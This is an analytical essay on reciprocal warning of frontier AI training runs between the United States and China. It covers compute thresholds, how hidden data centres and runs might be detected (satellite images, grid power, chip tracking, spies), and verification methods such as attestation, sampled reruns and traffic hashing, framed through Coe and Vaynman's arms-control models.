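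Monitoring exported chips is the closest existing idea to trading chips for transparency. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Washington may require such monitoring throughout the chips' working lives. The commentary also cites bills introduced in Congress in May 2025 that would require controlled chips to verify their location. These measures would give the United States some information about Chinese computing without giving China any about American training.

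### What should trigger a warning

A useful trigger has to apply before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Daley chooses compute because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, all of which leave evidence before the model is ready. But Daley calls compute a "feasible warning indicator, not capability itself", and a larger run does not always produce a more capable model.

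Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take a tenth as much compute in about two years at the slower rate, or seven months at the faster one. The governments could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would have to declare and monitor many more ordinary commercial runs.

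This problem is probably less serious for a warning than for a cap. A cap can fail if a single dangerous model falls below the threshold. But leading developers tend to use efficiency gains to build better models, so their largest runs would probably still trigger warnings. The arrangement would be more likely to miss a follower catching up with little compute. It could also miss a breakthrough that let small runs produce unexpectedly powerful models, which might be the surprise a government most wanted to avoid.

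Another gap is that reasoning models such as o1 can gain new abilities from computation after the main training run, without any new training run. According to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, although very heavy use would still need a large site. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says progress also comes from better data, better training algorithms and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. People outside the leading companies poorly understand how much each contributes.

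The wording of the threshold therefore matters. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a model's initial training and the same amount for reinforcement learning several months later. Each stage is below 10^26 FLOP, but their total exceeds it. A rule that added up all the computation behind a model would cover both stages, though the secretariat would have to follow the model for longer. Daley raises a similar accounting problem for runs divided between companies or countries.

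States could also warn each other when a model passed a test of an important ability, such as automating AI research. Barnett's proposal to exchange updates on internal capabilities would allow this. But these warnings would come only after at least some of the training, and they would reveal more than a declaration of compute. Barnett also cautions that tests often miss important abilities. Warnings based on tests would work better as a supplement to advance notice than as a replacement.

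Daley expects the parties to change what they monitor as the technology develops. Each change would give them a reason to renegotiate, perhaps after one state had gained a lead it was no longer willing to reveal.

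## Can a concealed training run be found in time?

A state that warns its rival of every large training run relies on catching the rival if it trains in secret. In the small model, the probability of detection was 30%, below the 40% at which declaring becomes the better choice. Nobody has measured the real probability, but recent studies show how much each detection method can contribute and what would defeat it.

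Most of the evidence concerns buildings and chips, which do not by themselves reveal a secret run. A spy can report a run even if nobody has located the building.

### Satellite images

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection by outsiders. It concludes that satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A site of that size needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, yet its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside such a small building looks odd.

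The smaller a training site is, the harder it is to identify by its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They also say they have not studied concealment in much depth.

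A single site small enough to escape satellites can't keep up with the frontier, though a site large enough to keep up might also go undetected. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, as in the earlier examples, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 290 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP and almost four years to match Grok 4's training compute. A site of 100,000 would need 29 days and about five months, respectively, for the same runs.

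Knowing where to look also helps a great deal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, commercial images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Images can expose a false claim about a known site. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

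Images can be used to assess what happens inside a data center, but less precisely. Estimates of power capacity based on the cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300. Photographs taken on a flight made for that purpose showed 35 gas turbines at the site, where xAI had permits for 15. But China and the United States are unlikely to allow each other such flights over sensitive sites.

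*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, also covers infrared imaging, which might show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature day and night because its chips run continuously. Geophysical sensors can help detect underground construction. Neither method would necessarily distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

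### Electricity use

Unlike most businesses, a 10-megawatt data centre uses power at a steady rate around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that size, which is few enough to investigate. But some other users, such as cryptocurrency mines, have a similar pattern. The United States alone has at least 137 of these mines, some far larger than 10 megawatts.

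Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers the harder case of distributed training, in which the operator spreads one training run across many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites periodically combine their results. The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 H100s, the most that the treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would leave unregistered.

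The servers at such a site draw about 16 kilowatts and cooling adds about 60%, for a total of roughly 26 kilowatts. That is as much as 20 American households use, so the site would be hard to hide in a home. That much power is less unusual for a business, since a federal survey suggests that about 943,000 of the 5.9 million US commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts.

A steady electrical load is a better clue. A training site runs close to its peak load all the time, while a typical business averages about half its peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average above 90% of their peak in a typical month. Inspectors could visit businesses with loads this steady.

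Power companies have found sites of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they had about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount that customers' meters recorded, which showed where power was going missing. It cut the theft by more than 80%.

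Power data alone would not reveal a small site that shared a meter with a much larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask 16 chips, and calculates how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years.

| Size of the secret run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
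|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. With 131 sites among 235,000, each visit has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding one, and about 5,300 visits over two years give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. These figures assume that an inspector always recognises a hidden site on arrival. Finding one site might not be enough, because the government would still have to show that it belonged to a large run.

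An operator could instead use fewer, larger sites. Parshall calculates that completing 10^27 operations in two years at one location would take roughly 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. This assumes less precise arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast as the kind used in the examples above. At the slower rate, the site would need about 40,000 chips. Even 32 megawatts is well within the range that satellites detect. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to mask it, and these are refineries, steel mills and other plants about which governments already collect a lot of data.

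These results apply much better to a government policing its own territory than to one watching a rival. Parshall assumes that the government can obtain data from its national grid and trust the meters. A foreign government would have to steal the data or accept what it was given, and a state hiding a training run could alter the records. The foreign government would also need that state's permission to inspect anything.

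Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid. Wilkins (2026) reports in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers on Military Bases* that in November 2026 the US Army offered land at nine bases for data centres and said it would not consider proposals without their own power generation. The plan is public and commercial, but it shows that a large site does not have to depend on the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that naval reactors can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts.

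Power meters might be more useful to a rival at a site the other state has already declared. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter could usually distinguish training from everyday use of finished models.

### Chip sales records

A government can count chips and try to trace where they went, instead of looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a known company. But the facilities Epoch AI had identified at the time housed only 15% of the 20.2 million. Epoch AI has identified more facilities since then, but they still account for less than half of the world's AI compute.

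Knowing who owns a chip often doesn't reveal who uses it, because most leading developers rent chips. Epoch AI also hasn't tracked individual chips from the factory. It estimates the largest purchases from Nvidia by starting with Nvidia's statement that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the likely buyers and checks the result against their capital spending. This method may be accurate for Microsoft or Meta but still miss a shipment of 20,000 chips.

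Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, because a million H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in about two weeks. But a cluster that large would need about a gigawatt of power, so satellites would almost certainly reveal it, which limits how much hidden compute a state can safely keep in one place.

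Governments could get better records than Epoch AI has. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the world's advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to its destination. Servers in known places could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and uses that key elsewhere.

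A commercial version is already in use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software against smuggling, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The system covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations Under Export Controls* (2026). Those chips are only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's total.

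The system would also help the two countries unequally. It could give American officials evidence about chips in Southeast Asia that Chinese companies use, but China learns nothing from the new requirement about training in the United States. The requirement also doesn't cover chips made in China, though they are a small part of world supply for now.

### Spies, whistleblowers and money

People inside a project can reveal what a training run is for and how well it is going, which images and sales records don't show. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls these people the project's "leakiest part".

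The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 0.05% chance per month of telling a rival, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance of a leak during a four-and-a-half-month run is about 68%. If 50 know, it is about 11%. A state that had to build a new site would probably be closer to the 500-person case. A state that used an existing commercial data centre might be closer to the 50-person case, because most of the staff would have no reason to think the work unusual.

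Distributed training uses more sites, with fewer people at each. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need a technician about once a year, so maintaining 131 sites would occupy one or two people full-time. Electricians, internet providers and the host businesses' own staff might also notice the equipment.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments protect whistleblowers and let international inspectors interview staff. They also suggest keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chip-making. If a well-known researcher suddenly stopped publishing, that might be a clue, as it was for Flyorov in 1942 when American physicists went silent. The clue would be weaker today because companies already keep much of their research secret. Purchases of chips and cooling equipment also leave financial records, although a state can hide them by paying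 through companies that buy the same things for ordinary business.

Intelligence from human sources is hard to schedule, and it exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme very late. A government that receives a report from one spy may want to confirm it before doing anything drastic, and the training run might finish in the meantime.

Combining several weak methods improves the chance of detection. If satellite images, chip records and spies each had a 15% chance of exposing a run in time, the combined chance would be 39%, just below the small model's break-even point. But this assumes that the methods fail independently. A state that carefully disguises a building will probably choose its staff carefully too, which would make the combined chance lower.

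### Distributed training and falling compute needs

One trend making hidden runs harder to find is progress in distributed training, which would let a state avoid the large sites that satellites detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

Distributed training is still far from frontier scale. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the largest published run of the main type as 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Rahman's simulations suggest that much larger runs are feasible, but they extrapolate a long way from small experiments. Spreading out a run also wastes compute, so the operator needs more chips. Rahman therefore ranks chip tracking among the best countermeasures,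 along with whistleblower programmes, limits on unregistered hardware and ordinary intelligence work.

The other trend is that the compute needed for a given level of ability is falling, by about threefold a year at the low end of Barnett's range. Scher and Thiergart add that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If both rates continued, a model that needs a 100-megawatt site today would need only a 10-megawatt site in about 18 months, and satellites might miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as compute needs fell, finding hidden sites would be the first part of enforcing an AI agreement to fail.

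As with compute thresholds, this is a smaller problem for warning than for a cap. In 18 months, a hidden 10-megawatt site might produce a model as good as today's best, but the best model would be considerably better by then.

### Discovery before and after completion

The US National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) describes timely warning as the purpose of a monitoring system. Daley argues that warning of a training run is timely only if it comes before the state has trained and copied the model.

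How long a rival has to find a concealed training run depends on whether the state needs a new data centre. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most data centres take 18 to 30 months from first concept to operation, and much of the work is visible from above. If the state uses an existing data centre, its rival has only the length of the run to find it.

States have good reason to keep runs short. A run that lasts too long loses to one that starts later with better chips, better methods and a larger budget. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting,

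T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, of algorithmic efficiency and of spending. These now grow by factors of about 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year. The formula uses their natural logarithms, which add up to 2.67, so T is 0.375 years, or four and a half months. To match Grok 4 in that time, a state would need about 106,000 H100-equivalents.

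If an agreement slowed the growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, the longest sensible run would last about two years. Parshall bases the two-year window for inspections on this case. A treaty that restricts AI development therefore gives inspectors more time to find a violator than reciprocal warning does, because reciprocal warning lets development continue at full speed and leaves them with months.

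Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 5% chance of discovering a secret training run in any given month. It would have a 71% chance of discovering a two-year run before it ended, but a 21% chance of discovering a run of four and a half months. If the state first spent two years building a site for the shorter run, and the rival had the same monthly chance of noticing the construction, the chance of discovery would rise from 21% to 77%. If the state used an existing building instead, and the rival needed two months to confirm its discovery and react, the rival's chance of stopping the shorter run would be 12%.

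Random inspections of small sites are an exception. An operator who wants to finish in four and a half months rather than two years needs more than five times as many sites, so each visit is more than five times as likely to find one. This roughly makes up for the shorter time inspectors have to search.

Parshall uses a simple rule for what all this means for deterrence. A rational actor evades only if its expected gain exceeds its expected penalty:

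(1 − p) × gain > p × penalty,

or p < gain/(gain + penalty), where p is the chance of being caught. With the small model's gain of 10 and loss of 20, a state evades if p is below 33%. The small model's own break-even point is higher, at 40%, because it also counts the net cost of 2 that a state bears when it declares a run.

The rule assumes that a state that is caught gains nothing. That is roughly true if the rival discovers the run early enough to stop it. If the rival finds out later, the state is penalized but keeps the model, so even certain discovery would deter it only if the penalty were greater than the gain. The penalty may well be smaller by then, because the rival can no longer stop the run and may be wary of a state that already has the more capable model.

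Late discovery can add to the deterrent effect of a modest chance of early discovery. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of losing 20 because its rival catches the run in time, and an 80% chance of finishing and gaining 10. On average it gains 4. If the rival always learned of a finished run eventually, a penalty of 5 for late discovery would cancel that gain. Losing the rival's future warnings might be a sufficient penalty if the state valued them, and the rival could impose it without sanctions or force.

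A larger prize makes deterrence harder. If the gain were 40, early discovery alone would have to be 67% likely to deter the state, and late discovery alone would require a penalty of more than 40. Parshall recommends that inspectors aim for a higher chance of detection when evaders expect more from a frontier model. In the grid study, raising that chance from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections. A government watching a rival cannot add inspections in this way, and it might be unable to impose any penalty afterwards if the hidden run gave the rival a decisive lead.

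## Can a declaration be checked without giving away secrets?

Even if a state could find every data centre its rival owns, it would not know what the chips inside were doing. When the rival declares a training run, the state needs to check that the run matches the declaration and that no undeclared work is happening at the same site. Inspectors with enough access could check both, but they would also see things the rival wants to keep secret.

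Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their view, fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, only partly explains why arms control is rare, because a state can remove that fear by giving its rival enough access. They set out to explain why states so often refuse to give it.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

State B could arm itself, and state A wants to prevent this. In each period, A either takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up, or offers B a peaceful settlement of their disputes. B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and may then invest in arms. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it at once. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so if B is open. A never raises a false alarm.

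Without a deal, B arms and stays closed, and A either tolerates this or fights. B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in their proofs that B isn't trying to hide its arming, which A expects anyway.

In a deal, A offers B a more generous settlement for as long as B does not arm. A deal without inspections relies on what A can learn by itself, for instance from satellites and spies. It is possible only if

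δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(WnB − VpB).

The values below are invented. W stands for a payoff from conflict here, not for the value of a warning.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of investment succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost to B of one period of investment | 0.2 |
| τc | Chance that A detects a failed attempt without inspections | To be found |
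| S | Surplus: what the two states together save by having a deal | 1 |
| WnB | B's payoff from a conflict once it has armed | 8 |
| VpB | B's payoff if A catches it and the deal ends | 3 |

The right-hand side of the condition is B's expected gain from cheating. Cheating lowers B's payoff by 0.2 now and has a 10% chance of raising it by 5 in the next period, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.25. The left-hand side is the reward B puts at risk, which is at most the whole surplus, multiplied by the chance of losing it. B loses the reward if the investment succeeds, since success is public, or if the investment fails and A detects it. The deal works if 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τc) is at least 0.25, so τc must be at least about 0.20.

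The 20% chance of detection applies in every period, so if B kept trying, A would catch it before it succeeded about 64% of the time.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast B can arm (λ) and how much a deal saves (S). If λ doubled to 0.2, A would have to detect 72% of failed attempts. If instead S were 0.5 rather than 1, A would have to detect 51%. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, but in an arrangement for reciprocal warning, arming would correspond to training in secret. Both changes seem relevant there, because a state that already has the chips can finish a run within months, and a warning arrangement saves less than an arms limit, since both states go on paying for AI development.

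### When no level of openness works

Suppose A alone has only a 10% chance of catching B cheating. B could raise that chance to τo by admitting inspectors. If the inspectors learned only whether B was complying, B would lose nothing by giving them access, and some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

In practice, inspections may also improve A's prospects in a conflict, so a deal with inspections has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is the inequality above, with τo in place of τc and with the payoffs from a conflict that begins while B is open. The security requirement is

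1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1 − λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

WoA is A's payoff from a conflict while B is open, and VcB is B's payoff without a deal. The right-hand side is the total the two states can divide, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. The left-hand side combines what A could get by exploiting its inspections with what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If it exceeds 10, no settlement can give both states enough to stay in the deal.

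Continuing the example, suppose a conflict without inspections is worth 6 to A and 3 to B, and VcB is also 3. The security requirement then limits WoA to about 6.72, so inspections can add no more than 0.72 to what a conflict is worth to A. Suppose also that B loses whatever A gains. The outcome depends on how much military advantage each extra 10 percentage points of detection brings.

| A's gain in a conflict per 10 points of detection | Least detection A needs | Most detection B can safely allow |
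|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 24% |

In the first row, any level of detection from 23% to 46% supports a deal. In the second, B can allow at most 24%, well below the level A needs. A also needs more detection than in the first row, because a state that would do better in a conflict has less reason to reward its rival generously.

The trade-off is likely to be severe if other secrets are in the same places, or if the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, because inspectors then have to see more. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on making bombs from it. Producing the material is slow and takes a few large plants, while a state could turn it into bombs at any of its military bases.

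### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the programmes. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Iraq mostly obstructed inspections of sensitive sites, and senior American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

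Debs and Monteiro argued that inspections could not prove that Iraq had no hidden programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that intrusive enough inspections would have satisfied the United States, and point out that the Iraq Survey Group later managed a thorough search at modest cost. But that group worked in a country already invaded and occupied. Its success is good evidence that enough access can settle the question, but it gives no reason to think a government would grant such access voluntarily.

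Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could tell what a factory was making. The British government knew that such inspections could work, because the Allies had imposed them on Germany. It resisted them at home partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

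The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in the SALT I agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without its permission.

Satellites could not reliably track the smaller missiles covered by the INF Treaty of 1987, because these travelled on mobile launchers. In the first round of negotiations, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, they proposed access to a single production facility and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was banned, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also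 changed their minds, after concluding that their generals objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves, and the success of SALT I has another possible explanation.

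### Where data centres fit

Jane Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later examined which technologies make the trade-off severe. They considered how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which affects how much inspectors need to see. They also considered how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which affects how much else inspectors would learn.

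| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles in silos | Warships |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Production of nuclear fuel | Biotechnology, cyber weapons |

States have managed to limit technologies in the first three groups. They accept intrusive inspections of nuclear plants, for example, because a visitor to a reactor learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Nearly all agreements on technologies in the bottom-right group have failed. The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

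SALT I fits this scheme too. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the military missiles stood in silos and looked quite different from space rockets, which would have made them easier to count even without better satellites.

Daley places large AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology in how hard they are to check without exposing secrets. A cluster of thousands of chips is easier to recognise than a fermenter, which may make beer, vaccines or biological agents. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector could learn about all of them. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about AI as a whole. They expect attempts to control its military uses to fail because military and civilian systems will look alike.

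Reciprocal warning would avoid part of that difficulty. If states have to declare every run above a threshold, inspectors need only check whether the chips are training a model on that scale, whether or not the run is military. The wide use of data centres would still be a problem, because inspectors would be looking at machines that also do secret work.

### What a check could reveal

Even a few figures can tell a rival something useful. In the earlier example of a 100-day run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a rival that learned the site had 87,000 H100-equivalents could calculate that the developer was using 40% of its chips' maximum computing capacity. A much higher percentage would suggest an engineering method worth stealing.

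According to Daley, a monitor confirming the size of a training run might ask how the chips connect to each other, how busy they are, what data passes between them and what the training software does. The answers could reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the security services. A series of routine reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The state also has to consider what a rival with better AI might infer from the same records years later.

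In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) argues that states need "demonstrable control" over what a monitor collects. A state hosting an inspection can decide where the inspector goes and confiscate their notes, but it can't stop them from looking around or prove what they remember. A fixed camera gives more control, because the two states can agree on its direction and resolution. Vaynman expects AI tools to make control harder, since the monitored state can't tell what its rival's software will extract from an innocent-looking detail. The rival could explain how the software works only by giving away secrets of its own.

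### Methods that aim to reveal less

An article in Lawfare suggests that a state could run an agreed program on its private data and use cryptography to prove to its rival that the result is correct, without showing the data. The United States and China could then check each other's compliance while keeping their secrets.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a state declaring its work at a data centre whose location is known has to show both that it carried out the work as described and that this work accounts for the site's computing power. No single technique verifies both well.

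#### Chip attestation

An AI chip can use a secret key stored inside it to sign a digital statement about the software it is running. This is called attestation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, with suitable devices attached to the chips, even a military data centre cut off from all networks could release only brief, verifiable statements of compliance.

Both states would have to trust the hardware. China might suspect that an American chip contained hidden functions, and the United States might suspect that China had tampered with the chips in its possession. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single way of vetting a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A later software update cannot remove the kinds of sabotage the survey describes.

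Companies have begun testing related methods on finished models. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran in a protected environment that started only when both Google and an outside organisation had approved the task. The protection added less than 5% in computing overhead. But the outside organisation could not inspect all of the code, and Google's own services signed and verified the proof that the environment was secure. A rival state probably wouldn't accept those limits, even if an auditor working with Google might.

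#### Rerunning sampled work

Another method is to repeat small parts of a training run. The state saves snapshots of its model during training, along with the data and instructions it used between them. An examiner picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training for each and compares the result with the next snapshot. If the examiner does this in a data centre that both states trust, only the verdict has to leave it.

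Reruns rarely match the original exactly, even when a state is honest, because different chips and software handle the arithmetic slightly differently. *OVIG* (2026) proposes accepting small discrepancies up to a limit set by experiment. A state might be able to hide something within that limit. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an unsolved problem.

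Rerunning confirms what the state declared but doesn't show that the state declared everything. To check for undeclared runs, inspectors can add up chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. At 40% of top speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million. If inspectors can account for 68% of the site's chip-hours, too few remain for a secret run of that size. The state could keep almost a third of its computing private, but it could still combine unexamined hours from several sites for a run of that size.

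Cankaya and colleagues propose catching omissions at the edge of the site. Devices on every cable in and out would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The rival would receive only the hashes. It could later choose some and require the state to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to the rival. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were.

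An optical splitter would let the state see everything that reached the rival, so the two would not need a processor they both trusted. The device would catch the results of secret work as they left, but not the work itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying a model out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but have not built it. They estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

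#### Cryptographic proofs and electrical sensors

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a state could use one to prove that a training run stayed within the declared amount of compute without disclosing how it trained the model. The difficulty is the time and computing power needed to produce such proofs for very large computations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time for a related kind of proof from minutes to milliseconds, but only for the answers of an already trained model. Training involves far more computation, though slower proofs could be acceptable for it.

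Electrical measurements can be taken without access to the model or its code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tests whether the current drawn by a single chip fits the work its owner has declared. One of the detectors could flag work that differed from the declaration but couldn't identify that work. It gave hidden training, honest training and non-AI computing almost the same scores, between 0.66 and 0.71. Nobody knows how well the method would work across the many chips used in a frontier training run.

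### How ready these methods are

None of these methods is ready for hostile states to use in checking each other's frontier training runs. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around both chip features and external devices. By contrast, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified.

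Scher and Thiergart also think most technical methods need years of work, but argue that physical inspections can often replace them. An early agreement would then be feasible only with inspections, the method that reveals the most. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper, instead looks for checks that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres.

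The field is small but growing. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop on such methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of another meeting, describes the field as tiny and short of money, with hardly anyone in mainland China working on verification for treaties. Chinese officials would therefore have to rely on foreign-designed equipment and tests, which is a poor basis for a system that depends on mutual trust. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures together.

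The United States could also test some of the tools by itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying them in enforcing export controls. It rates checks on a chip's location as not invasive at all. But location is the easy part to check, because it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

### Daley's feedback loop

Better technology may not make an agreement easier. Daley argues that the difficulties of verification reinforce each other:

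1. A state fears that its rival will learn too much, so it restricts what monitors can see.
2. The restrictions leave the rival less certain that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government or legislature use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks reveal more, and the state's fear of espionage grows.

AI can speed up the cycle because the same software that spots a violation can draw conclusions about permitted work. Coe and Vaynman's model can illustrate this. Suppose unaided detection is 10%, and each extra 10 percentage points of detection adds 0.3 to A's prospects in a conflict. A needs at least 25% detection and B can tolerate up to 34%, so a deal is possible. Now suppose that better analysis raises unaided detection to 12% but doubles the military value of what inspectors see. A now needs 35% and B can tolerate only 24%, so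 a deal is no longer possible.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the equipment and the rules should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, rather than relying only on monitors' promises to ignore what they aren't supposed to see. The inspected state should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The INF sensor did something similar by revealing the answer to one question about each missile and hiding the rest.

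Testing for filterability would involve asking a system many questions, combining the answers with other information and measuring how much leaks. Daley cites research that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it a conjecture that this could work for frontier computing against a hostile state. Filterability also can't limit what intelligence agencies learn from satellites and spies. Filtering may not have to be perfect, though. In the second row of the earlier table, cutting A's gain per 10 points of detection from 0.5 to 0.4 would be just enough to make a deal possible.

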